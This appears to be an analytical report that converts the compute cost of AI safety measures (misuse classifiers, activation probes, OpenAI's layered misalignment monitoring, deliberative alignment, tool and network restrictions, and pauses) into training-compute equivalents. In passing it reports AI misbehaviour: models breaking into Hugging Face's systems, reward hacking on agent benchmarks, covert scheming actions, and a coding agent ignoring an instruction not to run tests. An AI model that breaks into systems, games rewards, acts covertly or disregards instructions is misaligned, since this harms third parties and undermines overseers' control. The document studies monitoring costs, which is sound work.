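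An overhead measured on one system is therefore a poor forecast for the next. With an e of 1.5, the 2025 figure converts to 38% more training compute, and the figure from a year later converts to 1.5%. The savings came from reusing activations and escalating selectively, which other developers can also do. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of papers from January 2026, reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic had arrived at the same basic design. Google's probes use a single middle layer and screen only the input, while Anthropic's use every layer and screen both input and output.

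Forecasts can also be too low. Both companies' systems detect misuse by customers, which is rare and often visible in a single conversation. A developer that also wants to detect misbehaviour by the model may have to examine long sequences of actions, and OpenAI's recent experience suggests that this takes far more compute.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own models

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* put the compute used by a new internal monitoring system at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. The announcement came after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI introduced the monitoring along with new restrictions on tools and network access.

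The system first runs detectors on the model's activations at every token it generates. The detectors pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each more sophisticated and compute-intensive than the last. These examine the model's tool use, available reasoning and full sequence of activity for signs of data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. If a violation of a critical security boundary seems likely, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's later *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

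OpenAI required this monitoring for all tool-based reinforcement learning and evaluations of models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, it concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical hacking abilities, and it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. The 20% is an average, and OpenAI says the figure varies substantially between workloads.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors, so the company-wide overhead can't be calculated from the 20% figure alone. If the share were 30%, monitoring would add 6% overall. The article also cites a spokesperson who told The Register, a technology news site, that the cost reflects internal research and that the company will not pass it on to customers. That doesn't reduce the compute used. In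 remarks quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the monitoring systems, so other work presumably had less.

The two-stage formula suggests why this system uses so much more compute than Anthropic's 1%. If the activation detectors take almost no compute, f × c₂ must be about 0.2. The investigators could be using as much compute as the original activity on a fifth of the traffic, or twice as much on a tenth. OpenAI has published neither f nor c₂. In Anthropic's system, an f of 5.5% and a total of about 1% imply that the classifier uses roughly 18% as much compute as the guarded model on the exchanges it sees. An investigator that reconstructs what an agent did over a long task could easily use more than that.

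For Astra's everyday use with tools inside OpenAI, the training equivalent is 10% to 31%, the same as for any other 20% overhead. This applies only to monitored work, such as research that OpenAI's staff do with Astra. Customer queries have this overhead only if OpenAI monitors them in the same way.

### Monitoring a training run

Compute used to monitor a model's attempts during reinforcement learning is a one-time part of producing the model. It already counts as training compute, so the exchange rate does not apply.

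The increase in training compute is the monitoring overhead multiplied by generation's share of reinforcement learning compute and by reinforcement learning's share of all training compute. Assume that generation is 60% of reinforcement learning compute, and that reinforcement learning is half of training. Monitoring at 20% then adds

0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.06

or 6% to training compute. Putting the same 20% through r^e would give 10% to 31%, up to five times too much.

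Both shares are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them. By the operation count introduced at the start, generation takes 2N of about 10N FLOP per token, or only 20%. Generation's share is higher if the developer discards many attempts without training on them. It is also usually higher when measured in processor time, because processors generate text less efficiently than they train on it. The table shows how much monitoring at 20% adds to total training compute.

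| Generation's share of reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning is 10% of training | Reinforcement learning is 50% of training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 2% |
| 60% | 1.2% | 6% |

This compute does not make the model more capable. An outside observer who counted it as ordinary training would overestimate the model's effective compute by 6%. If the developer's budget is fixed, the rest of training gets 1/1.06, or about 94%, of the compute it would otherwise have had.

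A developer may monitor both a model's training and an internal research agent that runs on the model. The two factors then multiply, giving a combined equivalent of 1.06 × 1.10 to 1.06 × 1.31, or an increase of 16% to 39%. For a user whose queries go unmonitored, only the 6% from monitoring training applies. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the monitoring of training separately from that of internal deployment. Evaluations are a further category because developers run them for each model, but they are neither training nor ordinary use. If evaluations took 1% as much compute as training, monitoring them at 20% would add the equivalent of 0.2% of training compute.

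A two-stage system may save less compute in training than in deployment. Training can inadvertently reward a model for scoring well without doing the intended task, which is known as reward hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three of the most capable open models did this in 50% to 96% of attempts on three common agent benchmarks. At such rates, the assumption that harmful cases are a negligible share of traffic fails, and even a perfect detector would send at least half of the attempts to the classifier. If the detector adds 0.1% to compute and the classifier adds 25% on the attempts it checks, the total extra compute would be between 12.6% and 24.1%, compared with 1.5% when the detector sends 5.5% of cases to the classifier.

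Goodfire, which sells monitoring tools, describes using a second language model to judge outputs at scale as slow and prohibitively expensive, and proposes relying on activation probes instead. OpenAI evidently considers 20% acceptable for its riskiest work, but monitoring with probes alone would add almost nothing on either scale. If a developer wants only to find the faulty tasks that encourage cheating, a second opinion on a sample of the flagged attempts could be enough, which would lower f again.

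### Reasoning about the rules before answering

A model can also do part of the checking itself. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes deliberative alignment, a method in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had models read safety principles and reason about them before acting. In some models, covert actions became about 30 times less frequent in controlled tests. The method is meant to change what the model does, whereas a separate check catches a bad answer after the model has started to produce it.

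The inference overhead depends on the number of extra tokens relative to the usual length of the work. Suppose the model writes 200 tokens about the rules. In an exchange that normally takes 500 tokens, this adds 40%, equivalent to 18% to 66% more training compute. In a task of 20,000 tokens, it adds 1%, equivalent to 0.5% to 1.5% more. The rules also add to the input, but the developer can process them once and reuse the stored results for every user.

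An agent may need to consider the rules more than once. If it writes 50 tokens about them before each of 100 actions, it adds 5,000 tokens to a 20,000-token task, or 25%. A separate classifier that examines everything adds as much. The developer could reduce this overhead by having the model reason about the rules only before actions that are hard to reverse, or only when a probe detects a possible problem. Using a probe this way creates another two-stage system, where c₂ is the compute for the extra reasoning.

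If the model also practises this reasoning during reinforcement learning, which uses half of the training compute in this example, and compute per attempt rises by the same 25%, total training compute rises by 12.5%. At e = 1, the combined equivalent is 1.125 × 1.25, or about 1.41.

### False refusals

A false refusal denies a user an answer to a harmless request but adds very little compute. If every user affected by the 2025 classifiers' 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals tried again once, inference compute would rise by at most about 0.38%. This would count as almost nothing in the r^e formula, although the user may have lost the whole value of the query.

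Converting refusals into training compute through test scores doesn't solve the problem, because a better-trained model behind the same check would still refuse the same questions. Suppose a model scores 80% on a test and gains ten points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Refusing 0.38% of the questions at random lowers its score by about 0.3 points, which 7% more training compute would nominally offset. The extra training would restore the average by improving answers to other questions, but the users whose requests the check blocked would gain nothing.

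Refusals and compute can also move in opposite directions. A developer sets the score above which the system refuses, and lowering this threshold increases refusals without changing the checker's size. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the design with a small screening classifier refused 0.036% of production traffic. Adding the probe cut compute by a factor of eight but raised refusals to 0.050%, or 14 more per 100,000 queries. Whether that tradeoff was worthwhile depends on the value of those 14 answers, which operation counts don't measure.

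The compute-intensive classifier's main benefit may be fewer false refusals. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to it and the full system refuses 0.05%, so more than 99% of the escalated exchanges go ahead. If the developer dropped the classifier and refused everything the probe flagged at that threshold, it would save about 1% of inference compute but refuse 110 times as many queries. A higher threshold would reduce the refusals but let more harmful requests through.

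The size of the reported drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The first figure is an increase of 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and was not statistically significant, according to NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block 95% of AI jailbreak attempts*. Anthropic's researchers later set up an earlier pair of classifiers for comparison, with a threshold chosen for few refusals, and the pair refused 0.073% of production traffic. The drop from that rate to 0.05% is about 32%. The 0.05% also counts all refusals, some of which were presumably correct, so the rate of wrong refusals may be lower.

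An average refusal rate over all traffic can hide a much higher rate on some kinds of request. These classifiers screen for requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so the harmless requests they are most likely to block come from scientists and students in neighbouring fields. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If half of a 0.05% refusal rate fell on the 1% of queries closest to the forbidden subjects, the system would refuse 2.5% of those queries.

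A refusal is more likely in a longer task. If an agent makes 200 exchanges during a task, each with an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, the chance of at least one refusal is 9.5%. Real refusals cluster by subject, so most tasks would have a lower risk and a few a much higher one. In a monitored training run, a false alarm can stop many processors. If one false alarm a week paused a run for two hours, the run would lose 1.2% of its time, even if the monitor used no additional compute.

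## Restricted tool use

Besides monitoring a model, developers can limit what it is able to do by restricting its tools. A tool is a program outside the model, such as a calculator, a search engine or a system for running code. The model uses a tool by writing a request and reading the output. A model that can run code and reach the internet can also attack other systems. OpenAI therefore included isolated testing environments and restricted access to networks and tools in the controls it announced in August 2026 for its more capable models.

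Removing a tool saves the tokens the model would have used to call it and read its output. The overall effect depends on whether the model does the tool's work in its own reasoning, takes more steps by another route, or fails. An inference overhead r exists only if more compute can restore the model's original performance. More compute can usually replace a calculator and partly replace code execution, but it can't supply facts that the model can't recall or infer.

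### Arithmetic without a calculator

*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager et al., 2025) tested eight frontier models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. The models were told not to use calculators. They did well on addition even with little reasoning, but improved on multiplication, division, powers and standard deviations only with long reasoning, using between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. Calculations with smaller numbers take fewer tokens. For numbers of up to ten digits, *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) recorded averages of 2,702 tokens for ordinary addition and 7,391 for multiplication in base 7.

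The overhead depends on how much of a task is calculation. Suppose a calculator call takes 100 tokens, the same calculation in text takes 10,000, and the rest of the task takes 20,000. With one calculation, r is 30,000/20,100, or about 1.5. With ten, it is 120,000/21,000, or about 5.7. For an exchange rate e between 0.5 and 1.5, the training-compute equivalent is 1.2 to 1.8 for one calculation and 2.4 to 14 for ten. These figures are minimums, because the models still made mistakes on the harder operations even after long reasoning.

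The overhead also grows with the size of the computation. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) points out that a program takes a few dozen tokens to write whether it checks ten numbers or ten million. Without the tool, the model has to write out every check in text. The table assumes 10 tokens per check, 50 for the program and 5,000 for the rest of the task.

| Number of checks | Tokens without code | r | Training equivalent |
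|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6,000 | 1.2 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 15,000 | 3.0 | 1.7 to 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 105,000 | 21 | 4.6 to 95 |
| 10 million | 100 million | 20,000 | outside any measured range |

Errors accumulate too. A model that gets 99.99% of steps right completes 10,000 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) found a sharp limit of this kind in recent models. The task is to reconstruct a hidden logical formula one term at a time from rows of data. To find the next term, the model must first cancel the effects of all the terms it already knows, so the calculation gets longer with each one. With 15 known terms and no tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 10 of 10 problems correctly and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered 6 of 10. With 127 known terms, each got 3 of 100. When they could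 run code, GPT-5.6 Sol got 50 of 50 and Claude Opus 4.8 got 49 of 50.

Repeated sampling alone would not have replaced the tool, even though the question contained all the information needed. At a 3% success rate, about 130 independent attempts would give a 98% chance of at least one correct answer, so r would be about 130 if one correct attempt were enough. But there are only 220 possible answers, so even random guessing would eventually include the right one. The difficulty is recognising it, which takes the same long calculation the models couldn't do in text.

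### Code that the model cannot run

Without running a program, a model can predict what it will do by reading the code, but can't observe the result. Koplow and colleagues gave two smaller models a program that had just solved the previous step, with no way to run it, and the models' accuracy on the next step was below 1%. The loss is much smaller in software repair, where reading the code often reveals the fault.

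*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu et al., 2026) tested three coding agents on 200 bugs from open-source projects. In one condition, the agents could run code freely. In another, they were instructed not to run tests, and the projects' dependencies were missing.

| Agent | Bug set | Fixed with execution | Fixed without | Tokens without, relative to with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lite | 64% | 63% | 0.44 |
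| Claude Code | Verified | 67% | 64% | 0.38 |
| Codex | Lite | 73% | 74% | 0.87 |
| Codex | Verified | 75% | 73% | 0.99 |
| OpenCode | Lite | 6% | 7% | 0.74 |
| OpenCode | Verified | 14% | 13% | 0.32 |

Claude Code sometimes ignored the instruction and tried to run tests. A safety rule would more likely block the commands outright. When the researchers blocked them on the Verified set, Claude Code fixed 63% of the bugs and used 62% fewer tokens.

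The gross overhead is therefore about 0.38, a large saving, but the net overhead also depends on the compute needed to recover the lost four points. If the score rises ten points with each tenfold increase in compute, recovering them takes 2.5 times the tokens and r is 0.95. If it rises only two points, the recovery takes 100 times the tokens and r is 38. The experiment can't show which rate is closer to the truth, because each set has only 100 bugs. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, but only one of the six comparisons passed a test for equivalence within five points.

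Running code helped so little partly because the agents' own tests were a poor guide to whether a fix worked. When Claude Code ran its own tests on bugs it failed to fix in both conditions, they passed at least once in 81% of cases. For Codex, the figure was 100%. The two commercial agents also made a single edit in more than half of their attempts, whether or not they could run code. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites similar work in which telling agents to write more or fewer tests changed the results by at most 2.6 percentage points. The loss from not running code would probably be larger in work whose outcome is hard to predict from the code, such as making a program faster or training a model.

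Other comparisons also show savings in some settings and extra costs in others:

- For questions about tables of data, *TopBench* (2026) reports that open models without a code interpreter wrote long, convoluted reasoning to justify estimates. Their token use fell sharply when they had one.
- For agents that browse websites, *The Tool Illusion* (2026) found that adding tools generally increased token use in all three systems tested, and only one of them took fewer steps.
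- For models that work with images, *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found neither a consistent gain in the number of problems solved nor a reliable saving in tokens.
- For coding agents, *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) found that allowing only code execution was cheaper than the best alternative in three of four settings. In the fourth it cost 14% more, a difference that was not statistically significant.

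A developer therefore has to measure r for its own agent and tasks. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (2026) proposes running each version of an agent several times on every task and reporting both the success rate and the average tokens used in successful runs. Without the success rate, an agent that succeeds only in its shortest runs could appear to save compute. If no run of a task succeeds, there is no average from which to calculate r for that task.

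### Facts the model does not have

Lin and Xu prove that a model cannot reliably produce some outputs without a tool. Their example is a tool that assigns each input a fixed random string of m bits. Without it, a model can only guess, and each guess succeeds with probability 2^−m, or about one in a million for 20 bits. For 256 bits, no feasible number of guesses would help. More training wouldn't help either, because the string is unrelated to anything the model could have learned. Both slopes in the exchange rate e = b/a are therefore zero, so the rate is undefined and the restriction has no training equivalent.

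No amount of training can give a model the contents of server logs recorded after its training ends. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) tested agents on 25 tasks with tools for searching system logs, team chat and project records. Removing the chat and project tools made no significant difference. Removing log search as well lowered accuracy from 36% to 24% for GPT-5.3-Codex and from 36% to 20% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are differences of three and four tasks, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

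A larger model may, however, reproduce obscure facts from the training data that a smaller one cannot. A developer who blocks internet access can also provide a stored copy of technical documentation, which supplies some of the missing facts but not those that nobody thought to store. If reading the documentation adds 5,000 tokens to a 20,000-token task, r is 1.25, which is equivalent to 12% to 40% more training compute.

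### What tools have been worth in training compute

The best-known estimates of the value of tools come from Davidson and colleagues, who measured it as compute-equivalent gain. These estimates are based on models from 2021 to 2023.

Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, could use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute, so the gain was above 20. WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that learned to use a web browser from human demonstrations. Training on eight times as many demonstrations improved its answers more than going from 13 to 175 billion parameters did, a gain of about 13. Learning to use the tools took about 0.1% of pretraining compute for Toolformer and 0.01% for WebGPT. Davidson and colleagues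 estimated that neither needed extra compute at inference.

If a tool has a gain of G, a developer who removes it can restore performance by multiplying training compute by G. G is therefore an upper bound on the restriction's training equivalent, and finding it requires no exchange rate. It is an upper bound because a substitute, such as longer reasoning, may have a smaller training equivalent. For a tool with a gain of 20, longer reasoning does so if it takes less than 20 times the inference compute at e = 1, 400 times at e = 0.5, or about 7 times at e = 1.5. Toolformer's true gain could be well above 20, because the estimate shows only that GPT-3's additional compute was not enough to match it.

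The comparison has errors in both directions. As in the PaLM example, the larger model also used more compute per token, here about 26 times as much, so the comparison underestimates the training compute needed to match Toolformer through training alone. But OpenAI trained GPT-3 on only 1.7 tokens per parameter, far below the compute-optimal 20. A better-trained model could have reached GPT-3's scores with less compute, which would make the gain smaller.

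Gains also apply only to the tasks on which they were measured. Toolformer's gain was above 7 on question answering, but its translation did not improve significantly even though it had a translation tool. If a tool with a gain of 20 matters for only 5% of queries, restoring the average score without it takes 20^0.05, or about 1.16, times the training compute, but restoring performance on those queries takes 20 times.

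For current agents, the training-compute equivalent of restricting tools could be higher or lower than for earlier models. Reasoning models can do much of the arithmetic that earlier models needed a calculator for, which makes that tool less valuable. But developers now train agents to plan around their tools, so removing one may disrupt much more than a single calculation. Lin and Xu compared a Qwen3-8B model trained to use Python with the ordinary model, giving each 256 attempts at 512 difficult mathematics problems. 15.4% of the problems were solved only by the model with Python, and 1.8% only by the ordinary model. Even on problems with little to compute, the model with Python solved about 9% more. Part of this advantage may come from its additional training, which the ordinary model did not have. The assumption that tool use adds no inference compute is also out of date, since Claude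 Code used more than twice as many tokens when it could run code.

### Restrictions that cost time

Some restrictions delay work without removing the model's tools, for example while engineers build an isolated environment or a person approves an action. After the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, OpenAI suspended the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each type of work separately. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. The company wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and some smaller experiments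 were still on hold in September.

A count of operations would miss much of this cost. On 7 August, OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure environments. Over the following week, the processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The increase offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the total allocation, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concluded that the compute had moved rather than stopped. By contrast, the July shutdown sharply reduced reinforcement learning compute while teams adapted their work.

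A delay can also be converted into a training-compute equivalent. If software efficiency improves tenfold each year, as Epoch AI guesses, two weeks of progress are equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(14/365), or about 1.09 (1.03 to 1.16 across Epoch AI's range). But a developer can't make up for a two-week delay by adding 9% to training compute, because the larger run would finish even later on the same processors. The calculation also assumes that all progress stops during the delay, whereas researchers can keep improving methods and testing other models.

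Delay should therefore be measured in its own unit, such as days added to the release date. A two-week pause adds 14 days if everything else is ready, and none if the release was already waiting for something that takes longer. How much the delay hurts a company depends partly on whether its competitors pause too. A company that pauses alone loses two weeks to its rivals, but none falls behind if they all pause together. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevent the behaviour that might require such a pause.

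Human approval causes the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose an agent works for an hour and waits ten minutes for each of six approvals. The task takes two hours but uses almost no extra compute, so r is close to 1. A company running many agents can give the processors other work during the waits, but a person who needs the answer still waits twice as long. With Astra, OpenAI may ask users of ChatGPT or its coding agent Codex to review an action when a monitor pauses a task. For software that uses the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops instead, so it fails rather than finishing late.

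## Query volume and the comparison with a training penalty

A developer trains a model once but runs inference every time someone uses it. The training-compute equivalent r^e is the same factor whether the model answers a thousand queries or a trillion. To compare how much total compute an inference overhead and a training penalty add, a developer also needs the lifecycle compute, which is training compute plus all inference compute while the model is in use.

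### Adding up FLOP

The simplest conversion counts the extra operations and divides them by training compute. If training takes T FLOP and lifetime inference would take I FLOP without the constraint, an overhead of r adds (r − 1) × I. As a share of training compute, this is

(r − 1) × I/T

The table applies the formula to a 20% overhead. Its last column gives the lifetime use of a model pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, like the larger DeepSeek-V4 model. An inference token takes a third as much compute as a training token, so total inference compute equals pretraining compute after 99 trillion inference tokens.

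| Lifetime inference relative to training | Extra compute relative to training | Lifetime tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 9.9 trillion |
| 1 | 20% | 99 trillion |
| 10 | 200% | 990 trillion |

In 2024, Epoch AI used a remark by Sam Altman to estimate roughly that OpenAI was generating about 36 trillion tokens a year, while training a model took around 10 trillion. Training uses about three times as much compute per token as inference, so a year of inference used about 1.2 times as much compute as a training run. A 20% inference overhead would have added 24% of a training run each year. This treats all of OpenAI's traffic as if one model had served it. Better figures may become available, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the company wants to report publicly.

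Adding up FLOP requires no exchange rate, but it assumes that the developer compensates for the constraint entirely with extra inference, even if more training would take less compute.

### The cheapest plan

Suppose a developer plans to use 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, and can trade an order of magnitude of one for an order of magnitude of the other without losing performance. Ten times the training compute would cut inference to a tenth, so the total would fall from 101 units to 20. Ege Erdil used this example for Epoch AI in 2024 and proved that total training and inference compute is lowest when inference makes up a share e/(1+e) of it, where e is the number of orders of magnitude of training compute that one order of magnitude of inference compute can replace. This share is half at e = 1 and a third at e = 0.5.

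The result follows from the definition of the exchange rate e, which is that cutting inference compute (I) by 1% at equal performance takes e% more training compute (T). The developer therefore saves compute by making the cut if 1% of I is more than e% of T, and by doing the opposite if it is less. Total compute is lowest when the two amounts are equal, so I = eT.

An overhead of r changes the problem because only 1/r of each query's compute now improves the answer. Let i be the inference compute per query. Without the constraint, performance stays the same as long as T × i^e equals some constant K. With it, the developer needs T × (i/r)^e = K, which is the same as

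T × i^e = K × r^e

The cheapest plan still has inference equal to e times training, so both grow by the same factor m. This multiplies the left side by m^(1+e), which has to equal r^e. Lifecycle compute therefore grows by

m = r^(e/(1+e))

For r = 1.2 and e = 1, m is √1.2, so each query uses about 9.5% more compute. The part of that compute that improves the answer is 8.7% smaller than before, but the extra training makes up for this reduction.

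Re-planning saves little when the overhead is small. If half of lifecycle compute goes to inference, a 20% inference overhead raises total compute by 10% without re-planning and 9.5% with it. The increases are 50% and 41% if the overhead doubles inference compute, and 450% and 216% if it multiplies inference compute by ten.

A developer who has not planned for inference at all has much more to gain. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) adds training and inference FLOP for models that reach the same loss. If a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters would handle 10 trillion inference tokens over its lifetime, replacing it with an equally good 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the data cuts total FLOP by 28%, which more than offsets a 20% overhead.

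Erdil's result assumes that the developer can predict demand before training. It also leaves out the falling price of computation, which makes inference in later years cheaper than training now. If developers have already used every known way to replace inference with training, inference could make up most of the total even in the cheapest plan.

### A 20% overhead against a 15% training loss

Suppose two safety measures reduce risk equally. Constraint A adds 20% to inference compute. Method B leaves a model performing like one trained on 15% less compute, so the developer needs about 1.18 times as much training compute (1/0.85) to recover the loss.

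The training-compute equivalent of A is 1.2^e. It equals B's factor when

e = log 1.176 / log 1.2 ≈ 0.89

A requires less compute than B below this exchange rate and more above it. The table shows how much each measure adds to lifecycle compute if the developer re-plans. For B, the condition for equal performance becomes T × i^e = K × 1.176, so lifecycle compute grows by a factor of 1.176^(1/(1+e)).

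| Exchange rate e | Training equivalent of A | Lifecycle increase from A | Lifecycle increase from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 6.3% | 11.4% |
| 0.89 | 1.18 | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| 1.5 | 1.31 | 11.6% | 6.7% |

Re-planning can't change which measure requires less lifecycle compute. Measure A multiplies K by r^e and measure B multiplies it by 1.176, and neither changes anything else in the problem. Lifecycle compute always rises with K, so the measure with the larger training equivalent also requires more lifecycle compute. This holds for any number of queries, provided that e stays constant over the range in which the developer re-plans.

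Adding up FLOP can reverse the ranking that the conversion gives. If the developer keeps the original plan and covers A with more inference and B with more training, A adds 0.2 × I and B adds 0.176 × T. A therefore adds less compute only if lifetime inference is less than 0.88 times training compute, whatever the exchange rate. At e = 0.5, A ranks better under the conversion, but with inference at ten times training compute, A adds 200% of a training run and B adds 17.6%. At e = 1.5, B ranks better under the conversion, but with inference at a tenth of training compute, A adds only 2%.

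The two methods give different results because these developers are far from the plan that minimizes total compute. In that plan, I/T equals e, and the two break-even points are almost the same, at 0.88 and 0.89. A developer with e = 0.5 and ten times as much inference as training uses a total of 11 times its training compute. By training more, it could get the same performance with a total of about 4.1 times its current training compute. Starting from that better plan, A would raise the total to 4.3 and B would raise it to 4.5, so A would then require less compute than B.

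Such a developer may have a reason for its plan, such as being unable to make the model any smaller. In that case its true exchange rate is well above 0.5. For a developer that minimises total compute, the exchange rate equals its ratio of inference to training compute. If it chooses ten times as much inference as training, e is 10 at that point, and B's compute penalty is much smaller by either method. A reversal is therefore a reason to check whether an exchange rate from published benchmarks describes the developer's actual options.

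Sometimes the developer can't re-plan, or has misjudged demand. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, calculate when extra training of a smaller model saves compute overall, by dividing the extra training compute by the compute saved per inference token. The same calculation for A and B, on a model with 33 trillion pretraining tokens, gives a break-even volume of about 87 trillion inference tokens. Below that volume, A uses less total compute if the plans stay fixed.

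When demand is uncertain, Zhao and Ren distinguish an option's expected compute from its probability of using less compute than the alternative. Suppose there is a 90% chance that lifetime inference will be 0.2 times training compute and a 10% chance that it will be ten times. A uses less compute than B in the first, more likely case. But average inference is 1.18 times training compute, so A's expected extra compute is 23.6% of a training run, against 17.6% for B. A developer who wants to minimize expected compute should choose B, even though B will probably use more.

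### What uncertainty in the exchange rate changes

For e between 0.5 and 1.5, A increases lifecycle compute by 6.3% to 11.6%. This range is narrower than the 10% to 31% range of A's training equivalent because the developer can shift toward whichever kind of compute is more useful.

Either A or B could use less compute over this range, but the wrong choice adds little. If the developer chooses B and e turns out to be 0.5, its lifecycle compute is 4.9% higher than with A. If it chooses A and e turns out to be 1.5, its lifecycle compute is 4.5% higher than with B. A modest difference in how much the two measures reduce risk could easily matter more than this extra compute.

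For any e in this range, a training method that loses less than 8.7% of effective compute imposes a smaller penalty than a 20% inference overhead, and one that loses more than about 24% imposes a larger one. For losses between these values, the developer needs a better estimate of e for its own model and tasks.

The overhead is also uncertain. If A adds 10%, the break-even exchange rate rises to 1.7 and A needs less training-equivalent compute throughout the range of e. If it adds 30%, the break-even rate falls to 0.62 and B needs less in most of the range. An error of ten percentage points in the measured overhead therefore matters about as much as the whole uncertainty in e.

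A developer can also apply an inference constraint selectively. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that users can spend 1,000 times as much inference on a difficult problem as on an easy one, while more pretraining raises the cost of every query. Similarly, B's penalty applies to every query because it is part of the model, but A may be needed only for risky queries. If those use a fifth of inference compute, A's average overhead falls to 4% and its training equivalent to between 2% and 6%.

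### Several constraints at once

Overheads multiply when one constraint applies to the compute that another adds. If a rule about reasoning makes answers 20% longer and a classifier adds 10% by reading every token, the classifier reads the extra tokens too, so total compute is 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32 times the original. If the classifier reads only the user's request, its compute doesn't grow with the answer, and the total is 1.30 times the original.

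Small overheads can compound. If five constraints each add 20% and their overheads multiply, r = 2.49. At e = 1, re-planning limits the increase in lifecycle compute to 58%.

Constraints overlap when one already provides what another requires. Suppose full-length reasoning uses 67% more compute than shortened reasoning, and requiring the model to state what influenced its answer adds 10% to the shortened version. If the full reasoning already includes those influences, the two rules together still add 67%, not the 84% given by multiplying 1.67 by 1.10. Training penalties can overlap too. If two data filters remove mostly the same documents, using both causes little more loss than using one.

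An inference constraint and a training method usually affect different parts of lifecycle compute, so their training equivalents multiply. At e = 1, A and B together are equivalent to 1.2 × 1.18, or 1.41 times the training compute, and they raise lifecycle compute by about 19%. The developer can check whether a set of constraints overlaps by comparing the measured overhead of the whole set with the product of the separate overheads.

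### Compute, money and hardware

In the extreme case, an operation used to generate text takes 50 times as much processor time as one used in training. During training, processors typically perform 40% to 60% of the operations they are theoretically capable of, according to Sardana and colleagues. This can fall to about 1% during text generation, because the model produces tokens one after another and the processor spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

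At that ratio, a 20% inference overhead equal to only 2% of a training run's FLOP would use as much processor time as the entire run. Developers can reduce the difference by processing many users' requests together and storing parameters less precisely, but the choice of unit can still change a plan considerably. Sardana and colleagues found that, for 2 trillion tokens of inference, a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model needs only 1.3% more FLOP than the model of equal quality that needs the least, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

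Erdil's result also holds when training and inference are measured in money instead of FLOP. Cutting inference by 1% still takes e% more training, whatever each operation costs, so a developer minimizes its total cost by spending a share e/(1+e) of its budget on inference. With e = 1, it would divide its budget equally. If each operation cost 50 times as much in inference as in training, that equal split would make inference only about 2% of its lifecycle FLOP. A developer's exchange rate should therefore be inferred from the ratio of its inference spending to its training spending.

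Ord says in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that frontier developers already spend more on deploying their models than they spent on training them. If they planned this to minimise cost, their exchange rate is above 1 and B is cheaper than A. But demand may instead have exceeded their forecasts.

The same differences in price affect how inference constraints compare with each other. Models use processors much more efficiently when reading text than when writing it, because they can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. Suppose a model generates text at 1% of its processors' capacity and a monitor reads the finished text at 50%. If the monitor adds 20% to FLOP, it adds only 0.4% to processor time, whereas reasoning that is 20% longer adds 20%. A monitor that writes long reasoning itself loses this advantage. For a decision about money, r should be the ratio of the cost with the constraint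 to the cost without it, and the formula for the re-planned cost still applies.

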